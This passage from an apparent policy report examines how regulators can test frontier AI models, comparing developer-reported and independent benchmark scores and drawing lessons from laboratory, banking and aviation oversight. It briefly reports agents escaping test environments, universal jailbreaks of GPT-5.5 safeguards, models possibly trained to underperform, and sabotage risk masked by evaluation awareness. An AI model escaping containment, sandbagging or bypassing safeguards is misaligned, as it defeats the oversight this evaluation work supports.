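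The dispute over the harness may therefore come after the test. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond. The response can be up to 50 pages long, excluding annexes of evidence. The provider could argue, and may well be right, that the harness misread the model's requests or gave the model unrealistic help.

Uuk welcomed the access powers in his comments on the Commission's March 2026 draft, but made seven recommendations. Only parts of one were clearly adopted in the final text.

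| Recommendation | Final text |
|---|---|
| Stricter rules on experts' independence and competence | Adds declarations of interest and grounds for dismissal. Past ties do not exclude an expert automatically, and there is no ban on joining a provider afterwards |
| Wider power to order urgent interim measures | Still applies only before formal proceedings open, with no express mention of models already on sale |
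| Confidentiality for companies that complain about a provider | No specific rule, only general protection for confidential information |
| A clear basis for repeated penalty payments | Mentions such payments but gives no grounds or amounts |
| Published summaries of findings, and a way for outsiders to submit evidence | Neither |
| Evaluation periods that suit the model's complexity and risk | No minimum period |
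| Access to versions with and without safeguards | No express rule |

The lack of an express rule on safeguards may matter less than it seems. If a provider's employees can use a version that refuses less, Article 2 lets the Commission ask for the same access. But without an express rule, a provider could argue that an internal version is not "the general-purpose AI model concerned", the phrase used in Article 92.

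The regulation sets a deadline for granting access but no minimum length for that access. The Commission can set conditions in each access decision, so it could demand a long test. The lack of a minimum is a bigger problem if officials are in a hurry or a provider presses for a short test.

Uuk compares the draft's independence rules with those of the European Medicines Agency, which bars experts who worked for the drug industry in the preceding three years, and the European Food Safety Authority, which requires experts to declare interests from the past five years. He accepts that such strict rules would leave too few AI evaluators today, and proposes ignoring past ties until August 2028. This seems sensible as long as experts have no current ties, because someone who recently built harnesses at a developer may be especially good at spotting a weak one. Uuk also wanted to ban experts from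 returning to a developer soon after their work as evaluators, which would address the risk that an expert might soften a finding in the hope of a job.

The decision not to require publication has the most serious consequences for everyone outside the Commission, because customers and other regulators might not find out if the AI Office measured a much higher score than the developer had reported. Some details of a hazard test should stay secret, but the Commission could publish the score, the version tested, the level of access and a general description of the harness without giving attackers much help.

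### No known evaluation by December 2026

By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced an evaluation under Article 92 and had enforced the safety rules only through information requests. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the first requests on safety covered independent external evaluations, among other subjects, and an Article 92 evaluation could follow if the answers are insufficient. Mätzler reports that the Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

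Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described a case against OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had escaped their test environments. Citing Euronews, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office sent the companies formal requests for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. In early November, according to ECO, Virkkunen said the Office was analysing the companies' first answers and had sent them further questions. She called information requests the usual first step and said investigations were possible. On 24 November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still described the matter as questioning.

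The case also exposed a possible gap in the EU's powers. Constantin reports that lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers models still in testing. If they are right, the AI Office might be unable to compel access to a model until it is on the market. The implementing regulation lets the Commission urgently block a model from entering the market if it appears to break the Act, so the Commission evidently expects to act before some releases. But an implementing regulation cannot extend the Act, and a court may eventually have to decide whether the Act applies to models still in testing.

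ENISA's tests of Mythos 5 and Astra do not fill the gap, because the agency negotiated its access. The power to evaluate such models is in Article 92. The Next Web attributes it to Article 55, which sets out providers' duties. ENISA had access to Astra within about a week of its release. It waited more than three months for Mythos after Anthropic agreed in principle in June, and Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) notes that selected partners had used the model during that time. When access is negotiated, the developer can largely decide when a test begins.

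Staffing may limit the AI Office as much as the law does. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* puts its safety staff at 40. A small team facing several new models a year will need outside contractors, developers' advice, or both. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside AI companies, according to Martino Lena. This would give officials closer access to a model before release, but they might come to rely on the company's tools and judgement.

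### Britain and America rely on agreements

Britain's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, recently renamed CAISSI) have tested far more models than the AI Office, although neither has a legal power like the one in Article 92.

| Body | Legal basis | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Compulsory access under Article 92 | Can match or exceed that of the provider's employees | No duty to publish findings |
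| AISI | Agreements with developers | Has included versions of GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals | Detailed reports on some models |
| CAISI | Agreements with developers | Has included unreleased models, often with reduced safeguards | Some reports, including a joint test of OpenAI's o1 with AISI in 2024 |

Agreements have practical advantages. Developers have given both institutes early access and special versions, and engineers who cooperate willingly can fix a broken interface in hours. But a developer that can refuse access to its next model has leverage over timing, settings and publication. An institute may avoid a quarrel over one report to protect its access to later models. No public evidence shows whether, or how often, this happens, and AISI has published findings awkward for developers, including the universal jailbreaks it found in every round of its testing.

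One of AISI's tests shows how a developer's contribution can affect what a result means. OpenAI reports that AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards with harmful requests OpenAI provided. AISI's experts used Codex to build a custom harness that kept their method of bypassing the safeguards in place from turn to turn, and it worked across the requests. Because the attack succeeded, OpenAI's choice of requests did not make the model look safer than it was. If the attack had failed, the result would have shown only that the safeguards held on OpenAI's requests, and AISI would have needed its own requests to draw a broader conclusion.

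### Advice from the company being tested

OpenAI sends outside evaluators guidance on elicitation. It asks them for a baseline run in Codex and calls this run a "common floor". OpenAI says evaluators can add stronger harnesses but should not rely only on a stripped-down interface.

The developer's advice can make a test more valid. OpenAI's engineers know which settings its models need, and an outside team might spend much of a short access period finding them. For example, an evaluator who tested GPT-5.5 on simulated cyberattacks without compaction could have reported a low score without realising that compaction, a common product feature, would raise it.

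This advice also lets the developer influence the test. The developer chooses which features to recommend and may not mention a stronger internal harness. It also has more reason to give thorough advice when a high score will help sell the model than when a high score will bring extra restrictions. Evaluators under time pressure may treat a recommended baseline as sufficient, even if the developer calls it a minimum. In *Finding the Right Fit*, GPT-6 Astra never got its highest score in Codex, so a regulator that tested only there could have underestimated the model.

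A regulator can measure the effect of the advice by running the same tasks in both an independent harness and the recommended one. Suppose it uses 100 tasks and gets these results:

| Runs | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Independent harness, first run | 40 |
| Independent harness, rerun | 40, of which 36 were also solved in the first run |
| Codex | 50, of which 35 were also solved in the first independent run |

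The rerun adds four tasks to the first 40, which is roughly how many a second attempt gains by chance. Codex adds 15, so it probably gives the model something the independent harness lacks, and the transcripts of those 15 tasks should show what. The model has solved at least 55 tasks in at least one of the two harnesses, and that figure is more informative for a hazard assessment than 40 or 50.

If Codex added only about four tasks, the regulator could report that the company's advice made little detectable difference. If the independent harness did clearly better, the regulator should ask why the developer had recommended a weaker one. To compare models from several developers, the regulator should still use the independent harness for all of them and report the Codex result separately.

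If the regulator designs its harness and completes an independent run before reading the developer's guidance, the guidance cannot influence that run. The regulator can then follow the guidance as closely as possible in a second test. Two tests cost roughly twice as much as one, though the regulator could reduce the cost by limiting the second to the tasks most relevant to the danger threshold.

Running two harnesses cannot reveal a problem that affects both. If the developer has supplied a weaker version of the model, left a safeguard on or trained the model to underperform, both scores may be too low yet agree closely.

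## How have developer-reported results compared with independent ones?

A regulator that cannot test every model might still rely on developers' figures if independent tests had usually confirmed earlier ones. Outsiders have rerun the tests behind many benchmark scores, which help to sell models, but behind very few results on dangerous capabilities, which regulators need most.

### A close match on GPQA

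The most systematic comparison uses GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared developers' scores with those from its own tests for models released between 2023 and 2025. It used the best-performing model it had tested from each of eight developers.

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
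| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

Mistral had not published a GPQA score, so Epoch used a third party's figure that the company had endorsed.

Epoch divided each model's gap by the standard error of Epoch's own score. These standard errors were between 2.0 and 3.2 points, so a gap would have to be about 4 to 6 points, or twice the standard error, to be statistically significant. None of the gaps was significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic over-estimation is rare.

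This test would miss a small exaggeration. The standard errors seem to come mostly from the small number of questions. A model that answers 73.2% of 198 questions correctly has a standard error of about 3.1 points (√(0.732 × 0.268 ÷ 198) ≈ 0.031), and Epoch gives 3.2 for Claude Opus 4.1. But if the developer and Epoch asked the same questions, most of that uncertainty cancels out in the comparison, so a gap of less than 4 points could be real.

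Six of the seven developer-reported scores were higher than Epoch's, and the average gap across all seven was 1.1 points. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in eight. Developers may have had a slight advantage, perhaps from better settings, but these figures show no sign of large exaggeration.

GPQA is an easy benchmark to run, as Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* explains, because the model receives a question and four possible answers and needs no tools. Testers can vary little besides the wording of the prompt and settings such as the randomness of the model's output. Epoch tried several combinations with gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model, and got average scores between 74% and 80%. Scores from repeated runs of a single combination varied by about as much.

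Two testers can get matching results from an invalid benchmark, because a model that has memorised the answers will score well whoever runs the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls that coding benchmark "increasingly contaminated" and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead.

### Splitting a gap into its causes

Larger gaps appear when a model has to use tools. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro in both OpenAI's Codex harness and Terminus-2, a harness that gives every model only a command line. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* also compares two Claude models' Terminus-2 scores with the figures Anthropic reported.

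| Model | Developer's score | CAIS, in Codex | CAIS, in Terminus-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7 | 54.7 | 50.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4 | 50.7 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.4 | 52.1 | 37.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4 | – | 56.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.6 | – | 51.4 |

The harness explains nearly all of the 15-point gap between OpenAI's reported score for the nano model and the model's Terminus-2 score, because the gap almost disappears in Codex. Someone who saw only the Terminus-2 scores might conclude that OpenAI had exaggerated the model's ability. The harness also explains 12.4 of the 16.1 points for the mini model and 4.2 of the 7.2 points for the full GPT-5.4.

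That leaves a gap of 3.0 points for the full model and 3.7 for the mini model. If two runs disagree on about 14% of tasks, as in Liu and Han's harness swaps, chance would produce a gap of more than 2.7 points only one time in twenty, so something else may have contributed. CAIS had found that models could look up the official fix on GitHub or in the project's saved history, and it blocked access to both. If OpenAI's runs left either accessible, that could have raised its scores, but this is speculation.

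Anthropic reported a lower score for Claude Opus 4.6 than CAIS measured, so developers do not always publish the highest score their models can achieve. Claude Opus 4.5 now has at least four scores on this benchmark (45.9%, 51.4%, 51.6% and 55.4%), two of them from the leaderboards discussed earlier. A regulator given any one of these scores without the name of the harness could not tell whether it was high or low.

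### Is there a usual advantage for the developer?

In their survey, Guo and colleagues estimate the developers' advantage on SWE-bench Verified at 2 to 4 points and attribute it to decisions about the harness. They base the estimate on two pairs of scores. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, 3.3 points above the best score in an open-source harness, and Google reported 76.2% for Gemini 3 Pro, 2.0 points above. The survey's table also contains much smaller gaps, of 0.3 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.5 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Guo and colleagues warn that these were not controlled comparisons, because the reasoning settings and the number of retries often differed.

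Vals AI, a company that tests models, has since run the same benchmark in mini-SWE-agent, the minimal harness that Liu and Han also used. The company's results, reported in *SWE-bench Verified*, differ from the earlier ones.

| Model | Developer's score | Vals AI's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9 | 76.4 | +4.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.0 | 75.8 | +4.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.2 | 76.4 | −0.2 |

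The advantage disappears for Gemini 3 Pro and is slightly above the survey's range for the other two models. The survey took its GPT-5.2 figure secondhand, from a report that Anthropic published about one of its own models. Three models are too few to establish a standard correction, and subtracting 3 points from every developer's score would make Gemini's less accurate.

Vals AI also tested two models in their developers' own products, and both scored lower there than in mini-SWE-agent. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.8% in Claude Code and 88.6% in mini-SWE-agent, while GPT-5.5 scored 76.4% in Codex and 82.6% in mini-SWE-agent. Differences in time and spending may explain part of the gap. Claude took about two minutes and cost $0.67 per task in Claude Code, compared with more than nine minutes and $1.92 in mini-SWE-agent. GPT-5.5's runs were also much shorter in Codex and cost about half as much.

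The set of tasks can differ too. Epoch reports that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks for o3 and o4-mini because of technical problems with the rest. Suppose a model solves 334 of those 477, or 70%. Its score on the full set could be anywhere from 66.8%, if it would have failed all 23 missing tasks, to 71.4%, if it would have solved them all. Leaving out less than 5% of the tasks could therefore produce a gap as large as the developers' supposed advantage. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch's own runs also leave out tasks, using only the 484 that work reliably on its computers.

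### A gap with no clear source

One of the largest reported gaps is for xAI's Grok 4. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* lists the model at 58.6% on SWE-bench Verified in SWE-agent, an open harness, and at 72 to 75% in xAI's own. It attributes the difference to the harness, but for reports on this benchmark it cites pages from Vals AI and Anthropic, not xAI.

The lower figure comes from Vals AI, whose *Grok 4* gives 58.6% without naming the harness. The company's later run in mini-SWE-agent gave 57.8%. The two results are close, which makes the lower figure fairly trustworthy.

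The higher figure matches a leak from before the model's launch. TestingCatalog's *Grok 4 benchmarks leak with 45% score on Humanity Last Exam* reported "72-75% on SWE Bench (for Grok 4 Code)", but noted that the leaked numbers might be placeholders. Grok 4 Code may also have been a different model from the one Vals AI tested.

xAI may have confirmed a similar figure at the launch, which was a livestreamed video. The Decoder's *Musk unveils Grok 4 as xAI's new AI model* reports that Grok 4 did best on the benchmark but gives no number, and Willison, in *Grok 4*, could not find a written version of the company's results. The clearest written claim came seven weeks later, when xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1* (2025) gave a score of 70.8% in the company's "own internal harness". That score belongs to another model, built for fast and cheap coding.

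The difference could therefore come from the harness, the model version, or a number that was never a real result. It should not count as evidence that xAI exaggerated or that its harness adds 14 points.

### Two disputes from 2024 and 2025

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch had built with OpenAI's funding. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10%.

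OpenAI had said at the announcement that it used a great deal of computing power, and its chart included a lower score close to the one Epoch later found. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more computing power or a different selection of problems. OpenAI staff added that the company had tuned the released model for speed and everyday use. The difference in computing power and the difference in model version probably both contributed to the gap, but nobody has published a test that separates their effects. The 25% score may have been accurate for the system OpenAI ran, but customers could not buy that system.

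When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised second place for the Maverick model on LMArena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Meta had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation, as it said in its announcement, but released a different version for download. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer, and LMArena changed its own rules. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it.

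The same company's GPQA score for Maverick was within 3 points of Epoch's. A developer can therefore report accurately on one benchmark and misleadingly on another, which limits how far a regulator can trust its overall record. The LMArena score was misleading because it described an experimental version of Maverick rather than the released one, so rerunning the test on the experimental version would have confirmed the high score.

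### When the outside tester is wrong

A gap can also come from the independent tester's mistakes. Testers often rent open-weight models from hosting companies, and Epoch found that GPQA scores varied with the host for every model it tried. Some hosts cut off answers early. Others refused requests when traffic was heavy, and Epoch's experiment counted those refusals as wrong answers. One service didn't pass on the setting for reasoning effort, so the model performed equally well at "low" and "high".

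The interface used to run a model can also affect its score. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported that its model scored 23 points higher on tau-bench, a test with simulated users, through its own interface than through the standard one that many testers use. An outsider who chose the standard interface for convenience could have wrongly concluded that MiniMax had inflated its score.

Epoch says testers have to experiment a lot with hosting services, trying to reproduce known scores. This is a sensible way to find faults, but it makes the outside result less independent. Suppose a tester gets 60% where the developer reported 70%, finds a bug, and reaches 69% after fixing it. The tester will probably stop looking for bugs. If the first run had given 70%, the tester might never have looked for any, even if one was inflating the score. Published outside scores may therefore agree with developers'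 scores slightly more often than fully independent ones would.

Testers also have ties to the industry through money and access. OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, paid for the computing Epoch used in its experiments on OpenRouter's platform. ARC Prize, which verifies scores on hidden tasks, accepts donations from five AI laboratories and says the donations do not affect its testing.

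### Reviews of safety claims

Many safety claims are harder to reproduce because they are arguments rather than scores. In a risk report, a developer uses test results, staff surveys and descriptions of its safeguards to argue that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. An outsider can check whether the evidence supports the conclusion, and METR has done this several times for Anthropic.

METR (2025) examined Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, the danger that a model's own actions contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic had concluded that this risk was very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* states that the company largely agreed with the reviews it had received, though not with every concern, and published without waiting to settle the rest.

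In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It was less satisfied with Anthropic's reasoning, mainly because evaluation awareness might have made the tests of the model's behaviour less sensitive than they needed to be. The same problem had led Apollo Research to decline a formal assessment of the model. METR also pointed to some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there might be more.

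METR's review of another Anthropic report was harsher. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its evidence included an internal survey on the use of its models. In May 2026, METR (2026) found this evidence inadequate because the survey had too few participants, its answer options were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". This small mistake made the result look more reassuring, and a reader of the published summary would have had little chance of finding it.

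METR still agreed with the conclusion, based on its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and the absence of any public report that the model had automated research in an important field. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) adds that neither the report nor the review applies to the more capable Claude Mythos Preview.

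METR benefited in both reviews from the passage of time. It said in March that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been on sale for weeks without a major incident. A regulator deciding whether to allow a release would not have that evidence. That evidence is also weak on sabotage, since a model that hid its misbehaviour well would cause no visible incident.

METR published both reviews with their criticisms intact, so Anthropic evidently did not control the conclusions, but it did control much of the evidence. METR (2026) says in the full sabotage review that Anthropic supplied the unredacted report and a draft internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR also assessed whether the redactions in the public version were justified. But an outside reviewer who questions a developer has to assume that most of the answers are honest.

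METR's independent evaluation of GPT-5 also relied partly on OpenAI's answers. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its own measurements were not misleading.

METR took a broader approach in early 2026 by assessing the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR could test internal models and read their reasoning, and it wrote a private report for each company. The companies had a say in how METR used their non-public evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers have to trust METR on this, but METR has less reason than the companies to hide a bad result.

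### Hazard tests that nobody repeats

Public institutes come closest to independently checking developers' hazard tests, but they mostly run different tests. OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute both tested GPT-5.5 on simulated networks, but neither result confirms or contradicts the other because the networks, budgets and pass rules differed.

Results on safeguards are just as hard to compare. OpenAI's improved defences stopped the best jailbreak it already knew of, while the institute searched for new jailbreaks and kept finding them. An official who read only OpenAI's result would have thought the safeguards much stronger than they were.

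GPQA scores are easier to check than unpublished hazard tests, so good agreement on GPQA does not show how far to trust those tests. Anyone can put the GPQA questions to a released model, so a developer that invented a score would soon be caught. Outsiders usually cannot obtain the tasks in a private hazard test or the version of the model with reduced safeguards. Hazard tests are also more likely to understate a model's abilities than to overstate them, since a company could report every benchmark accurately and still miss a dangerous capability through weak testing.

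The available comparisons are not a random sample. Epoch picked each developer's best model, which probably received the most careful testing, so its comparison may make developers look more reliable than they are. The disputes over o3 and Llama 4 became well known because the gaps were large, while accurate scores attract little attention. These cases may therefore make developers look less reliable than they are.

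Which models get independent safety evaluations depends largely on whether the developer cooperates. METR lists 15 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and September 2026. Twelve were partnerships and covered models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, without the companies' involvement. METR takes no payment for this work, although companies give it access and tokens.

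A company that has accepted one outside review can go without the next. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, had the authority to request an external review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The commentator thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so.

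## On what terms do other regulators accept a maker's own results?

Outsiders rarely repeat a developer's hazard tests, so an AI regulator often has to decide whether to accept the developer's own result. Regulators of chemicals, banks and aircraft have faced the same decision for decades. They lack the resources to redo most of the work, so they let companies produce the evidence and set conditions on how they produce it. Many of those conditions were introduced after a scandal or a disaster.

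### A laboratory that invented its data

A company that wants to sell a pesticide or a drug has to supply safety studies, many of them on animals. It runs the studies itself or hires a contract laboratory, and the regulator mostly works from the reports. In the early 1970s, the largest private laboratory doing this work in the United States was Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), near Chicago. Some of its rats decomposed before anyone examined them, and staff replaced dead animals with live ones without saying so. A former assistant testified that a manager made up body weights for periods when nobody had weighed the animals. At the request of its largest customer, the chemical company Monsanto, IBT changed "slightly tumorigenic" in a draft report to "does not appear to be carcinogenic".

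Regulators had approved products based on such reports. The Christian Science Monitor's *EPA sets a deadline for pesticide makers* (1983) reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency found 801 of IBT's tests invalid. The agency gave the makers of 34 pesticides 90 days to show that their products were safe or promise to do so. The article also reports that many products needed lengthy retesting, and that a federal court convicted three former IBT officials of mail fraud and of lying to the government.

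The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, had also found unacceptable work when it inspected laboratories in the 1970s. In December 1978 it issued rules called Good Laboratory Practice, and the EPA followed with similar ones in 1983. EPA's *Good Laboratory Practice Standards* (1989), the current version for chemicals other than pesticides, works roughly as follows:

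1. Before the study begins, its director signs a protocol that gives the purpose, the methods, the doses, the measurements and the proposed statistical analysis. Anyone who changes the protocol later has to record the reason, and the director signs and dates the change.
2. Staff record the data promptly. If they correct an entry, they must leave the original readable and explain the correction.
3. A quality-assurance unit, whose members take no part in the study, inspects the work, looks for unauthorised departures from the protocol and compares the final report with the raw data.
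4. The laboratory keeps the raw data for years and lets government inspectors see and copy it. If a study lasts more than four weeks, it also keeps a sample from each batch of the substance.
5. The study director and the company that commissioned the study sign a statement that they followed the rules, or describe every difference.

The quality-assurance unit also keeps a master schedule of all the laboratory's studies, which makes it harder to repeat a study until the result improves. Monsanto had arranged for IBT to repeat some studies after disappointing results, and under the present rules both the original and the repeat would appear on the schedule. Inspectors can see the schedule but normally not the unit's notes on the problems it found, presumably so that its members will write frankly.

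False or misleading data and "significant omissions" can lead to civil or criminal penalties. The EPA may refuse to accept a study that broke the rules as evidence that a chemical is safe, but still rely on the same study as evidence of harm. The company has to submit the results either way.

FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (1978) also lets the agency disqualify a laboratory if its violations damaged the validity of its studies and milder measures would probably not work. The agency may then presume that all the laboratory's studies, including earlier ones, are unacceptable until the companies that relied on them prove otherwise, so a laboratory that falsifies one customer's data risks its whole business.

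### What the laboratory rules cannot do

The rules have not ended fraud. In May 2025, FDA rejected data from two Chinese laboratories that test medical devices, according to Bloomberg Law's *FDA's Device Center Rejects Data From Two Facilities in China* (2025). FDA's *Notifications on Data Integrity* explains that both had copied results from other studies or created false or otherwise invalid data. The agency now rejects all their study data until they fix the problem. It reports an increase in unreliable data from outside laboratories and tells device makers to verify every result independently before submitting it.

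Selective recording is harder to spot than copying. BioSpace's *FDA issues warning over Eurofins' selective recording that 'compromises' data* describes a Pennsylvania laboratory where some analysts wrote down counts of microorganisms only in certain circumstances. An inspector watched a microbiologist fail to record results. The company reviewed its records and interviewed its analysts, then concluded that the affected results were valid. The agency rejected that conclusion because the records were the very thing in doubt. (These were tests of drug components and finished drugs, which fall under manufacturing rules rather than Good Laboratory Practice.)

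A laboratory can also follow every rule and still run a poor test. ENSSER, a European network of scientists critical of industry-run testing, objects that Good Laboratory Practice does not guarantee a study's scientific quality. It also argues that governments should have set up an independent testing system after IBT. ENSSER is right on the first point, because the rules mainly govern how a laboratory documents and supervises its work, and leave the choice of method to others.

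The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes guidelines that supply much of the method for testing chemicals. Its members must accept each other's data if the laboratory followed both these guidelines and Good Laboratory Practice. The Government of Canada notes that since 1989 this requirement has applied only to countries that inspect laboratories and audit studies. A Canadian official can therefore accept a German study without having it repeated, because the method is familiar and a German authority monitors the laboratory.

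### Trials registered in advance

In trials on patients, good records alone don't prevent selective reporting, because researchers usually measure many outcomes and can decide afterwards which to emphasise. If they measure ten unrelated outcomes for a useless drug, the chance that at least one crosses the usual 5% threshold for significance is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). The remedy is for researchers to name the primary outcome, which decides whether the trial succeeds, in a public registry before the trial begins. A prespecified analysis also fixes the statistical method. The American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000.

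Positive results became much less common at about that time. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8%). Registration probably explains some of the fall, but later patients may also have been receiving better ordinary care, which would leave less room for a new treatment to help.

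*Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' (ICMJE) prospective registration* compares trials from the same period and finds a smaller difference. Favourable results were reported in 31 of 35 unregistered trials (89%) and 251 of 390 registered ones (64%). This is consistent with registration restraining researchers, but researchers who don't register their trials may differ in other ways.

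*Funding source and primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* reports that many registered trials changed their primary outcome after they had started, and that these changes were associated with significant results. But the registry keeps the earlier entries, so a reader can find the change and discount the result.

### Banks that calculate their own risk

A bank must fund part of its lending with capital, mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors suffer. The amount depends on each loan's risk weight. A €100 million loan with a weight of 50% counts as €50 million of risk-weighted assets, and the bank needs capital equal to at least 8% of that, or €4 million.

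In the standardised approach, regulators prescribe the risk weights. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international rules for bank capital, also lets banks use their own models if a national supervisor has approved them. It allowed this for trading in 1996 and for loans in its Basel II rules of 2004. A bank's model can use detailed data on its own customers, so it may well be more accurate than the prescribed weights. The bank also saves money whenever its model produces a lower estimate of risk.

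Supervisors check banks' trading models by backtesting. Each day the model estimates a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days, and the bank compares the estimate with what happened. Over 250 trading days, losses should exceed a good model's estimates about 2.5 times. Under the 1996 rules, up to four of these exceptions had no consequence, five to nine normally raised the capital requirement in steps, and ten or more raised it by a third and cast doubt on the model.

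The test is fair, but it can't reliably separate good models from bad ones. A good model would have five or more exceptions in about 11% of years, while a bad one that averages exceptions on 3% of days would have four or fewer in about 13% of years. Loan risk models are even harder to test because large companies seldom default, so a supervisor might wait many years to learn that a bank had underestimated the risk.

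In January 2012, a JPMorgan Chase trading unit that was exceeding its risk limit adopted a new risk model, according to a US Senate subcommittee's 2013 report on the bank's "whale trades". The change cut the unit's measured risk overnight from $132 million to $66 million, on the same trades. The new model contained errors and relied on spreadsheets that staff updated by hand. The trades eventually lost at least $6.2 billion, and the bank went back to its old model.

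Comparisons between banks showed wider disagreement. In 2013, the Basel Committee published a study in which 32 large banks assessed the same borrowers. For most banks, the differences in estimates would have moved a 10% capital ratio by less than one percentage point, but for some outliers they would have moved it by as much as two points in either direction. In a companion study, banks assessed identical hypothetical trading portfolios, and their results again varied widely, partly because of supervisors' own decisions.

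*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, a study of German loans by Behn, Haselmann and Vig, provides better evidence that banks deliberately understated risk than disagreement over estimates, which does not show this by itself. Loans that banks assessed with their own models had lower risk weights than loans under the standardised approach, yet more of them defaulted. The banks also charged higher interest on them, which suggests that they knew the loans were riskier than the models indicated.

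The committee responded in 2017 with an output floor. A bank's total risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5% of the figure that the standardised approach would give. Suppose that figure is €100 billion, so a bank without a model needs €8 billion of capital:

| Bank's model gives | Figure that counts | Capital needed | Capital without the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| €80 billion | €80 billion | €6.4 billion | €6.4 billion |
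| €60 billion | €72.5 billion | €5.8 billion | €4.8 billion |
| €45 billion | €72.5 billion | €5.8 billion | €3.6 billion |

A model can save this bank at most €2.2 billion. Once its figure is below €72.5 billion, making the model more lenient saves nothing more. The bank still gains by lowering its figure from €80 billion to €72.5 billion, so supervisors have to keep examining models. The floor also penalises a bank whose loans really are safe enough to justify a lower figure, and may tempt it to buy riskier ones that would not increase the capital it needs. The EU is phasing in the floor and plans to reach 72.5% in 2030.

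The 2017 rules also bar banks from using their own models to set capital for operational risks such as fraud, and from using the most flexible kind of model for lending to large companies. This is partly because there is too little data to test the models' estimates.

### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies that new aircraft designs meet safety rules, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking. At Boeing, a unit of company staff could determine on the FAA's behalf that parts of a design complied, while the FAA decided which determinations to make itself. These employees often know the aircraft better than any official could, but Boeing pays and promotes them.

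Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which relied on that sensor alone and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had increased the software's power during flight testing. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international review that the FAA commissioned, concluded in 2019 that information about MCAS was scattered across Boeing's submissions. The FAA did not understand the system well enough to assess independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate.

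The majority staff of the House transportation committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had also held back an important simulator test, in which one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake and judged the result catastrophic. The certification work assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of responding employees who acted for the FAA perceived potential undue pressure.

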